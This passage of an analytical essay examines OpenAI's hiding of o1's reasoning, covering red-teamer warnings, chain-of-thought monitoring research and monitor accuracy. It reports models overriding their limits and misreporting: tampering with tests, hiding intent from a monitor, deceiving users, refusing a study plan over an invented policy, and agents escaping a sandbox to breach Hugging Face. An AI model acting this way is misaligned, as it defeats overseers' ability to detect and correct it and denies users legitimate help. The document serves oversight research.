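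A waiver would address the risk that the text upsets the person reading it, but not the risk from competitors or from readers who want harmful instructions. The proposal therefore answers only part of OpenAI's case, although it shows that the company had options between complete concealment and complete disclosure.

### The red-teamers' complaint and the safe harbor

Unlike Goodside, Figueroa did not say that OpenAI had misunderstood what he was doing. According to the post that Lodhi quoted, he had been too focused on red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) to notice the email that arrived "after all my jailbreaks". He had been trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards, as the company alleged, but he objected that he had a good reason: "we are researching for good!"

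A more accurate filter would not have flagged Goodside, but it would still have flagged Figueroa, because red-teamers and attackers may send exactly the same prompts and differ only in what they intend to do with the results. Landymore argued that hiding the reasoning created a wider problem for red-teamers by leaving more of the responsibility for making the model safe with OpenAI. Formal evaluators had a separate arrangement with the company, but Figueroa was using an ordinary account.

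Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had described this problem six months earlier in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024). They argued that the terms of service and enforcement AI companies used to deter misuse also discouraged good-faith safety evaluations. They proposed that developers commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts.

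Figueroa would have needed the technical part of the safe harbor, since the email threatened to cut off his access, not to sue him. With that commitment, he could have shown OpenAI what he was testing and kept using o1. OpenAI would still have had to decide who counted as a good-faith researcher, and a competitor seeking the reasoning could have claimed to be one. Requiring researchers to report their findings privately before publishing might help, because a competitor would gain little from telling OpenAI about a successful extraction. But the safe harbor would not have protected people who were only curious about an answer.

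### The rule in writing

The email referred users to OpenAI's general policies, and the company's current public explanations of them are still broad. Its help page about warnings lists attempts to "circumvent built-in safety filters or content restrictions" among the common causes but does not mention hidden reasoning. *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent OpenAI's safeguards as a prohibited use, along with terrorism and weapons development. On the same page, OpenAI says it uses automated systems to detect possible violations. A user could read both pages and not realize that asking about the model's reasoning might count as a violation.

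Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, is more explicit. In its Azure documentation, it tells developers that they may request a summary of the reasoning through an API setting, though the system may not produce one for every request. It warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning in any other way may violate its Acceptable Use Policy, and that it may slow down or suspend service for customers it catches.

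In September 2025 an Azure customer asked for help after Microsoft applied this rule to his company, throttling its service and giving it 24 hours to fix the problem (Powell, 2025, *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*). Microsoft could then suspend the affected service and, after that, the whole subscription. Powell said the company had not changed its prompts recently and asked which one had caused the violation.

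Microsoft's notice included sample error messages for two types of violation. The biosecurity message explained that the information could help or harm people, and linked to an OpenAI blog post and to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. The message for "chain-of-thought distillation" gave no reason and linked to OpenAI's advice on writing prompts. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so the label implied that the customer was copying the model. The notice Powell posted does not indicate that Microsoft had evidence of this beyond the prompts.

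On 8 October, almost two weeks after Powell's post, a forum moderator replied that Microsoft would restore the service the next day. He passed on advice to remove phrases such as "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning" from the company's prompts. OpenAI had discouraged the same phrases in 2024 because its models did not need them. Azure customers who used these phrases could now also lose service.

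This created a conflict for companies that wanted to show their own staff how the model reached an answer. In *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*, a discussion on the software-hosting site GitHub, an Azure customer whom Microsoft had contacted about distillation violations said that its internal chat tool displayed reasoning steps and that its business needed this feature. Someone replied that prompts asking for reasoning steps look like attempts to reach the model's internal thoughts, and advised the customer to show users the summaries instead.

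## The safety reason: leaving the reasoning free of training pressure

OpenAI could describe questions about o1's reasoning as attacks on a safeguard only if hiding the reasoning served some safety purpose. In the launch post, the company compressed its safety case into a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. To monitor a model through its chain of thought, OpenAI needs the model to write candidly, even about things it should not do.
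2. If OpenAI trains the chain of thought to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and behave as before. OpenAI must therefore leave the reasoning alone in training.
3. Reasoning that nobody has trained to look acceptable may contain text that OpenAI is unwilling to publish.
4. OpenAI must therefore hide the reasoning from users.

Experiments since 2024 support the claims about candour and concealment. The conclusion about users has much weaker support, and OpenAI's own researchers later described a way around it.

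### What a monitor gains from candid reasoning

In 2024, some researchers doubted that a monitor could learn much from a chain of thought. In a 2023 experiment, researchers had added a feature to the questions that biased the model's answers, and the model's reasoning did not mention it. In another experiment that year, researchers corrupted the model's reasoning, and the model sometimes still gave the right answer, which suggested that the answer had not come from the text.

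In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that people had read too much into these results. Suppose a machine controls a woman's voice and makes her say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets her name the language of Paris herself. If she says "French", she contradicts the earlier words, but she is hardly hiding anything. nostalgebraist also argued that the text should be informative, because a model working through a long problem has to carry its intermediate results forward in the words it writes, so much of its work must appear in text that people can read.

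nostalgebraist did expect reasoning to become unfaithful if training pushed against revealing it, which is the danger OpenAI had described. Neither had experimental results to offer on that point.

In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They first measured how much candid reasoning helps a monitor detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. At the time, OpenAI was training its most advanced model, a relative of o1, on programming tasks that counted as solved once the code passed a set of tests. The model found two general ways to get credit without writing working code.

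The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for such cheating. When GPT-4o could read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions and final output, it caught 95% of the cases involving these two hacks. Without the chain of thought, it caught 60%. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, says the model often stated its plans in phrases such as "Let's hack".

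The 95% figure covers only cheating that the researchers already knew how to find. They chose these two hacks because a simple text search could identify them, which let them check the monitor's results. They said they had seen few hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not looked systematically. The monitor with access to the reasoning also had slightly lower precision than the one without it, at 77% against 81%. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the scoring counted a flag for any other kind of cheating as a mistake.

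Baker and colleagues set a more practical standard than the launch post's "faithful and legible". They called reasoning faithful with respect to a behaviour if it contained all the information relevant to predicting that behaviour, whatever else it left out. Legibility depends on the reader, since a monitor that can read only English will fail on French reasoning that another monitor might read easily.

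### Training with and without a penalty

Baker and colleagues then tested the claim that matters most to OpenAI's argument, that training the reasoning to look acceptable teaches concealment. They gave a less advanced model programming tasks in which some tests were failing. They deliberately made the tests easy for the model to alter, but told it not to alter them. They could detect this cheating automatically by restoring the original tests and running them again.

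One copy of the model received a reward whenever the tests passed. Cheating was easier than fixing the code, so the model soon learned to cheat, and its chain of thought was explicit about this. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case of cheating.

Another copy received the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This copy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but still at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. Its reasoning now read like that of a programmer working through an ordinary bug, until the model tampered with a test.

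This would be hard to notice outside an experiment. A developer with no independent measure of cheating would see more tasks completed and fewer alarms, and would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

Light pressure helped early in training, when the penalized model was more capable than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. To compare the two more fairly, the researchers also tried using the monitor only after training, discarding any solution it flagged and asking the model to try again, up to 32 times. The rate of cheating that passed this filter began to rise in the penalized model about a quarter of the way through training, but stayed low in the unpenalized model. However, the unpenalized model later often failed to produce any solution the monitor would accept. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the reasoning and treat even light pressure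 with "extreme caution", because they would find it hard to tell when a model had started to hide its intentions.

The experiment shows that a penalty on reasoning can produce concealment, but it is less informative about the training that OpenAI ruled out in 2024. The researchers penalized signs that the model intended to cheat, whereas the launch post referred to "policy compliance or user preferences". A penalty for swearing, or for naming a poison, might remove those words without affecting what the model writes about its plans. Baker and colleagues thought that training the reasoning to comply with usage policies could also obscure harmful intentions, but they did not test this.

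The researchers also made it easier for the model to hide its cheating by not letting this monitor see the model's actions. A monitor that could see them would have caught cheating this simple. More elaborate cheating might be harder to hide in any case, since the model may need to reason about it explicitly. The researchers expected this need to shrink as models become able to do more without writing their reasoning down.

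Models are much worse at changing their reasoning when someone simply asks them to. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a March 2026 news report, researchers from OpenAI and three universities gave models instructions about how to think, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most of the models followed these instructions less than 10% of the time. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", its reasoning included a note that it had used the word, followed by four more uses. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

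These results are reassuring about reasoning that developers have not put under training pressure, because a model that can't avoid a single word on request is unlikely to be good at disguising a plan. But a training penalty can reward successful concealment repeatedly, whereas an instruction gives the model only one chance to comply. Monitoring may also become harder as models grow more capable, a finding by OpenAI described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December.

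### The text OpenAI would not publish

OpenAI only had to claim that some untrained reasoning would contain things the company would not put in an answer, which is surely true across millions of conversations. Baker and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks for help producing a dangerous chemical. The model may write down information about the chemical before deciding to refuse, leaving harmful material in the reasoning behind a harmless refusal.

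*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024), a paper from OpenAI, includes a chain of thought from o1 that shows a milder case. A user had written a request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded message. The model decoded it in its reasoning and found that the user wanted to take payments for a pornographic website in a way the police could not trace to him. It consulted OpenAI's policy, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and refused in one sentence.

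That reasoning contains little that would help a criminal, although OpenAI had cut several passages. It does reveal something about OpenAI's rules, because the model paraphrases them and argues about how they apply to the request. Someone could use that to find a wording that o1 would accept. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for hiding the reasoning, but it would have been a better one than just saying that the company did not want to show unaligned text.

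Even if o1's raw reasoning often contained disallowed material, that would justify withholding only the chains of thought or passages that contained it, not hiding from customers how the model wrote a matrix program or solved a crossword.

### Showing is not training

OpenAI's appeal to monitoring gives it no reason to hide the reasoning from users, even if monitoring does need candid reasoning, penalties teach concealment, and some of the text is unfit to publish. Critics called this part of the argument a non sequitur soon after the launch, because a company can show users the reasoning without training on their reactions to it. Training changes a model's reasoning only if some reward, penalty or example depends on what the reasoning contains.

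The best reply, which OpenAI didn't give in its launch post, is that a company that shows users the raw chain of thought will find it hard to avoid training it. Baker and colleagues made this explicit by listing "Showing CoTs to users" among the incentives to put direct pressure on the reasoning. If users can see the reasoning, it has to comply with the company's usage policies, and the obvious way to achieve that is to train it to comply.

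Publishing the reasoning can also affect training unintentionally. AI companies sometimes show users two responses, ask which they prefer, and use the choices in training. If users can see the reasoning, they may reject a response because a passage in it is rude or confused, and training will then discourage such passages. Baker and colleagues pointed out that this could happen even if users see only a summary, as long as the summary influences their choice. Hiding the raw text was therefore not enough to prevent this. OpenAI would also have had to keep such choices out of training or collect them with the summary switched off.

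The reply therefore identifies a real risk, but concealment is an odd remedy for it. OpenAI is the one tempted to clean up the reasoning, and hiding the text leaves it in sole control of both the reasoning and the training. If the raw text were public, outsiders could notice if a new version stopped writing about its doubts or its plans to cut corners. With the text hidden, OpenAI faces less pressure to clean it up but is also less likely to be caught if it does. Whether or not it showed the text, OpenAI could have addressed the danger more directly by publicly committing to keep graders and user ratings away from the reasoning.

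In March 2025, OpenAI suggested a middle course for developers who wanted to show users policy-compliant reasoning. They could pass the reasoning through a separate model, "such as a CoT summarizer or sanitizer". The reasoning model stays free of training pressure because the separate model controls what users see. A sanitizer, as the name suggests, would remove or rewrite the unacceptable passages and could leave the rest unchanged.

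OpenAI had used a summarizer in ChatGPT from the start, so it already had half of this solution in 2024. A sanitizer would show readers much more of the reasoning, but it is riskier because it has to catch every harmful passage in a long text, while a summarizer can leave out the details. Since either tool avoids showing the raw text, the safety argument can justify keeping unfiltered reasoning from the public, but it can't explain why developers received no reasoning at all through the API, not even the summary that OpenAI had tested and considered safe enough for ChatGPT subscribers. Baker and colleagues noted that showing only summaries probably also makes a model harder to copy, but they set that benefit aside as outside their subject.

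### How OpenAI taught safety rules within the reasoning

Readers immediately noticed that the launch post seemed to contradict itself about whether OpenAI had trained its policies into the chain of thought. Some interpreted it charitably to mean that the model had learned to reason about the rules but its reasoning did not have to obey them. Three months later, Guan and colleagues described the method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, in enough detail to check that interpretation.

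OpenAI started with a reasoning model it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The researchers gave this model prompts on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and extremism, along with the text of the relevant OpenAI policy for each. They told the model to analyse its proposed answer and cite the parts of the policy that applied. The model then wrote a chain of thought that discussed the policy, followed by an answer.

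A second model read the same policy, the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, then scored the result. Because it could miss a problem on any one reading, the researchers had it score each result several times and kept the lowest score. They discarded results that scored badly.

Next, the researchers removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the remaining chains of thought and answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. Because the prompts no longer contained the policy, the model had to learn to recall it. Afterwards it could recognize when a request raised particular rules, such as those on illicit behaviour, and reason about them without being given the text.

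During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model answered safety-related prompts and the judge scored its answers against the policy, but this time the researchers hid the chain of thought from the judge. They wrote that they did this to avoid "direct optimization pressure on the CoT" and reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. If the model considered breaking a rule in its reasoning but gave a good answer, its score would not suffer.

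The charitable reading of the launch post was therefore partly right. In reinforcement learning, where a model can learn by trial and error what a grader will accept, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the grader. In supervised fine-tuning, however, it trained the reasoning directly. The judge at that stage was told to rate the answer "as well as the quality of the chain of thought", so a chain of thought could affect whether OpenAI kept an example to train the model on.

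Taken literally, OpenAI's statement that it "cannot train any policy compliance" onto the reasoning does not fit o1-preview, the model customers were using when they read it. OpenAI applied the supervised stage to all its o-series models, so o1-preview had learned from examples of policy-compliant reasoning. According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI added the reward from a judge that could not see the reasoning only for o1 and o3-mini. Without that reward, there was not yet any need to protect o1-preview's reasoning by hiding it from the judge.

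OpenAI could answer that imitation is a much gentler influence than a penalty. In the programming experiment, the penalized model could learn over many attempts what the monitor would miss. A model that imitates a fixed set of examples gets no such feedback. The examples also teach the model to consider the rules in its reasoning, without punishing it for mentioning a forbidden idea.

That defence has some force, but OpenAI's researchers saw a risk in imitation. Baker and colleagues wrote that this method could introduce less monitorable reasoning, which later reinforcement learning might then strengthen. Melody Guan, first author of the deliberative alignment paper, also co-wrote theirs. A model trained only on examples that calmly cite policy and reach the approved conclusion may learn to make its reasoning look that way, whatever else influences its answer.

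The results suggest that OpenAI gave up little by hiding o1's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues found that o1-preview followed OpenAI's style rules in 1% of replies to users who might harm themselves, while o1 followed them in 92%. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, o1-preview scored 0.66 and o1 scored 0.88. The two models differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. But o1's scores make it harder to argue that safety training requires a judge to read the model's reasoning.

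OpenAI later applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI's report on joint work with the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming. In tests, the share of cases in which the model withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

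OpenAI cautioned that these results depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. The training had shaped that reasoning, which makes it weaker evidence than it was before. OpenAI also warned that the models may have become better at recognizing tests and that rare but serious failures remained.

### The argument over o3's reasoning

OpenAI confirmed in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that it had used deliberative alignment for these models too. Researchers later published samples of o3's reasoning, which were much stranger than o1's rambling English. Words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" appeared where they made no obvious sense, and the model sometimes repeated them in long loops.

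In 2026, researchers argued online about what this showed. One side held that reinforcement learning on final answers makes a model's language drift away from ordinary English unless the developer prevents it. They saw o3's odd vocabulary as the result of putting little pressure on its reasoning, and the tidy English of rival models as a reason to suspect that their developers had trained it to look that way. They also thought OpenAI's supervised safety examples had made o3's repetitive loops worse, because samples from before safety training contained far fewer of them.

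The other side replied that models from many companies, some more capable than o3, reason in fairly normal English, which suggested that o3's training process was unusual. It also objected that the drift theory might be impossible to disprove, because its supporters could treat garbled reasoning as confirmation and clear reasoning as a sign that the developer must have intervened.

The objection is a good one, and outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing how each company trained its models. Both sides agreed that OpenAI's supervised examples had affected o3's reasoning and had probably made it less legible, which surprised them. This complicates OpenAI's argument, which assumes that pressure on the reasoning pushes it towards pleasant-looking text. In o3's case, the pressure seems to have come from safety training and to have made the text harder to read. It doesn't seem to have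 taught o3 to leave out its intentions, since the model still readily wrote that it planned to misbehave.

### Accidental grading

Safety researchers at Redwood Research praised OpenAI in 2026 for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of optimization. The praise appeared in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which criticized OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

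Redwood Research estimated that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error. A person could have inspected 100 random samples of the reward system's inputs, or an automatic test could have altered the reasoning in each sample and checked whether the score changed.

OpenAI then found that it had made the same kind of mistake. A system it had built to detect training on the chain of thought showed that some graders in earlier training runs had been able to read the reasoning. These graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outsiders, who published their assessment in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

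OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done substantial damage, mainly because access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no difference in monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

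The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. For example, if the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the graders marked it down each time, this would happen in about 15 of every million training attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

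Whether such a small share could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guessed ten trillion tokens, in which case even a small fraction of the affected attempts would contain more than a billion tokens. OpenAI cited experiments in which larger numbers of samples had not noticeably changed the reasoning, but these did not test whether a model stops making rare admissions. The reviewer put the probability that the error had suppressed mentions of dangerous goals, or something comparable, at around 3%. The review added that a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence would have no reason to be convinced, because the company had withheld too much of the relevant information.

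Hiding the reasoning from customers had not prevented any of this, because the pressure came from graders in the companies' own training systems. OpenAI found its mistake by auditing those systems. The danger in OpenAI's argument against publication, that readers' reactions will influence training, may still be real, but none of these disclosures is an example of it.

Training can still affect the reasoning when graders never see it. Training a model to give polite and compliant answers can change its reasoning too, because the same network writes both. Redwood Research suspected that this effect had done more than the accidental grading to make Anthropic's models less open in their reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on any habits of concealment. Baker and colleagues identified a subtler problem in their own work. When a monitor catches a model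 cheating, the developers fix the flaw it exploited, but flaws that a model exploits without mentioning them remain. Over time, this could favour cheating that never appears in the reasoning.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence a developer should gather before continuing to train an advanced model by reinforcement learning. One of them, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a standard for future training, and OpenAI has not always met it in the past, as with the graders of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. These evaluations could reveal damage from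 pressures that no rule about graders would prevent.

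## Whether OpenAI monitored the reasoning it kept hidden

Leaving the chain of thought alone in training does little for safety unless someone reads it afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it "may wish" to monitor the chain of thought in the future, but it had already run the monitoring trial described in its system card.

### The deception monitor of September 2024

OpenAI built what it called a "rudimentary" monitor to look for deception. It defined deception as knowingly giving a user false information, or leaving out something so important that the user might come to believe something false. The monitor was GPT-4o with a special prompt. It read o1-preview's chain of thought and final answer, labeled the response as deceptive or not, and gave a reason.

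OpenAI ran the monitor on responses to about 100,000 synthetic ChatGPT prompts. In December it reported a second run, for the full o1, and sorted the flagged responses into partly different categories.

| | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 | 43 |
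| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 | no such category |
| Overconfident answers | 18 | no such category |
| Invented policies | no such category | 91 |
| Other | 221 | 46 |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI called it intentional if the chain of thought contained evidence that the model knew the statement was false. The invented brownie links belong in this category, and most of the other cases also involved requests for references that o1-preview could not look up. The "Magic" answer, in which the model left out its doubts, was one of the 18 overconfident answers. Most answers in the "other" category were harmless, including some that were cut off at the length limit.

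OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor had caught no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for any reason "other than satisfying the user request". That exception covers the brownie links, since the user had asked for references.

### What the 92% accuracy figure can support

Before the trial, OpenAI tested the monitor on a small internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive responses from o1-preview, and it classified 92% of them correctly. An 8% error rate seems far too high for finding something that turned up in fewer than 1% of responses. At that rate, the monitor would misclassify about 8,200 of 102,443 responses, ten times the number it flagged.

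But most of those mistakes can't have been false alarms, because the monitor raised only 811 alarms. Even if every one of them was wrong, the false-alarm rate on these prompts would be about 0.8%, assuming that most of the responses were honest. OpenAI's categories suggest a rate of about half that, because 404 of the alarms were for unintentional hallucinations or "other" cases. These don't appear to meet its definition of deception, which requires the model to know what it is doing.

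The number of deceptive responses that the monitor missed is unknown. Any estimate depends heavily on how many of the test responses were deceptive, which OpenAI did not publish. Assuming all the monitor's errors on the test set were misses, it missed 16% of the deceptive responses if half of the set was deceptive, and 80% if only a tenth was. At the first rate, the 407 flags that fit the definition would imply about 485 deceptive responses in the trial, and at the second, more than 2,000. The 0.79% is therefore the share of responses that the monitor flagged, and the true rate of deception could be lower or higher.

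The monitor also depended on o1-preview being candid. If the model had not written that it could not retrieve real links, the monitor might have classified the brownie answer as an unintentional hallucination or not flagged it at all. OpenAI did not report how well GPT-4o would have done with the answers alone, so the trial doesn't measure how much the hidden text helped.

OpenAI said it used synthetic prompts in the trial rather than real users' conversations, but it did not explain why. Privacy may have been a reason, although the company already ran automated checks on real conversations to enforce its usage policies.

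### Invented rules in the full o1

The monitor flagged less than a quarter as many responses in OpenAI's December run, and the number of intentional hallucinations fell by almost 90%. The largest category was now a new one, in which o1 made up an OpenAI policy and withheld information to comply with it.

In one example, a user asked for help with a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university. In its chain of thought, o1 reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI to cheat, and that it should not write the text because "It's doping." It told the user only that it couldn't help. OpenAI did not consider this true deception, but the example shows how monitoring can help, since a developer who read the reasoning could see that the model had refused because of a rule that did not exist.

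The fall in the number of flags is harder to interpret, because the full o1 may have been more honest or may have written less about what it was leaving out. OpenAI had checked the monitor's accuracy only on responses from o1-preview. The December system card says the responses in the second run came from o1-preview, but that sentence is probably left over from the September version, since the results are different and OpenAI attributes them to o1.

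The December card also included advice from Apollo Research, which had tested o1 for scheming. Apollo recommended monitoring the chain of thought for scheming whenever a model carries out a task by itself, with tools, in high-stakes settings such as automated AI research. This would show what current models were doing and give developers a working monitoring system before more capable models arrived.

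### Looking at production conversations

By March 2025, OpenAI could say that monitoring had let it detect models subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up when a problem was too hard. Its main evidence was the study by Baker and colleagues, which examined models in training and did not show how often customers received deceptive answers.

OpenAI published its first figures on that question with GPT-5, eleven months after o1. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that read "a large set of conversations representative of real production data". The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5.

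This time OpenAI reported the two kinds of error separately. On an internal test set, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct. If the production sample contained a similar mix of conversations, the two errors nearly cancel out, and the corrected rates are about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. That is a large assumption, because the share of correct flags falls when deception is rarer, and OpenAI again did not publish the test set's composition.

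The rate for o3 is about six times the 2024 rate for o1-preview, but the two aren't directly comparable because the prompts and the monitor's validation were different. OpenAI also said that some of the deception it counted in 2025 was relatively minor.

OpenAI used the monitor's results to check a change in training. It had given gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example by disabling tools the model needed, and had rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The results suggested that this training had helped in every category of deception except one, in which the model decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required it to, often because there were no relevant sources.

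Six days after the system card appeared, *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, called the card the first explicit statement by any leading developer that the company monitored reasoning in production. The claim goes somewhat further than the card. OpenAI described reading a sample of conversations to estimate how often deception occurred, and did not indicate that the monitor could intervene during a conversation. The gpt-5-thinking responses came from a "near-final version" of the model, so at least some of them were probably generated for the study. Still, this monitoring was much closer to what the launch post had suggested than the 2024 trial was.

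### Measuring how much a monitor can see

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to measure how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour. They use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. If the model's behaviour changes, the monitor has to find the evidence of why.
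- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test concerns something the researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict the result from the model's reasoning or actions.

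The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it lets through. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero because it lets no innocent case through.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

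Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a series of models in which the largest used about a hundred times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning revealed more about its behaviour, but it needed more computation to answer each question. OpenAI called this extra computation a "monitorability tax" and wrote that developers might have to accept it when the stakes are high. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

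OpenAI found very low monitorability, one of its weakest results, on Scruples, a test of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). This matters for the 2024 argument because OpenAI's example in the launch post was monitoring for signs that a model is manipulating its user, and flattery is a mild and common form of manipulation.

After the models had answered, OpenAI also asked them about their behaviour, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The original chain of thought remained in context, and the models wrote a new one before replying. This new reasoning gave the monitor more information than the replies did. OpenAI concluded that the models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". A customer who asks the same question through the API sees only the reply, not the new reasoning, and by default the system has already discarded the original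 reasoning.

OpenAI later promised in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* to report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It included a section on monitorability in the GPT-5.5 card. In April 2026 it also added results to the old GPT-5 card, where gpt-5-thinking scored higher than o3. These scores indicate how well monitoring would work, but not how much of its models' work OpenAI actually monitored.

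### The agents whose reasoning went unread

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of them escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report on the incident, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), includes the clearest statement of what its monitoring had covered until then.

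OpenAI wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had "long been part" of its development process, including for its internal coding agents. But this monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of models for coding "rather than research workloads", which include training and testing. Nineteen months earlier, Apollo had recommended monitoring agents in high-stakes settings. Testing an unreleased model's cyberattack skills with some of its safeguards switched off seems a clear example of a high-stakes setting.

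The first warning came from a different kind of tool, a cybersecurity monitor, which detected scanning on the research network on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using a software server as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

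OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs that had contributed to the main model involved, to see how often agents had communicated without permission. The overall rate had stayed fairly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply. If OpenAI had monitored the chains of thought for this behavior during training, it might have seen the trend before it tested the model.

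OpenAI now aims to monitor the chain of thought in "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". OpenAI said in its August report that it was extending the monitors to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, where they look for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft and similar behaviour. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

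OpenAI claimed that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it did not report how many false alarms the system would have raised over those weeks. The alert of 27 June also shows that staff can receive a warning and let the test continue. The rule that they must pause an activity unless they can show the alert is false may therefore matter as much as the better monitor.

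### Live monitoring, and a model that reveals less

OpenAI brought the same kind of monitoring to customers in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and automatically stop a task if they find any. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, the classifiers cover all external use of Astra with tools, at a "significant compute cost". That description does not include conversations in which Astra uses no tools, so the commitment would not cover a user whom the model flatters or misleads in one.

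OpenAI has therefore monitored the hidden reasoning, as it said it wanted to be able to do, but it expanded this monitoring slowly. It took eleven months to move from synthetic prompts to conversations representative of real use. Another year passed before it announced monitoring that could stop a customer's task, and it applied this to agents first. Starting with agents makes sense because an agent can do damage before anyone reads its answer. OpenAI has described no routine monitoring of customers' conversations for deception during most of the time that the reasoning was hidden from them, though it may have done more than it published.

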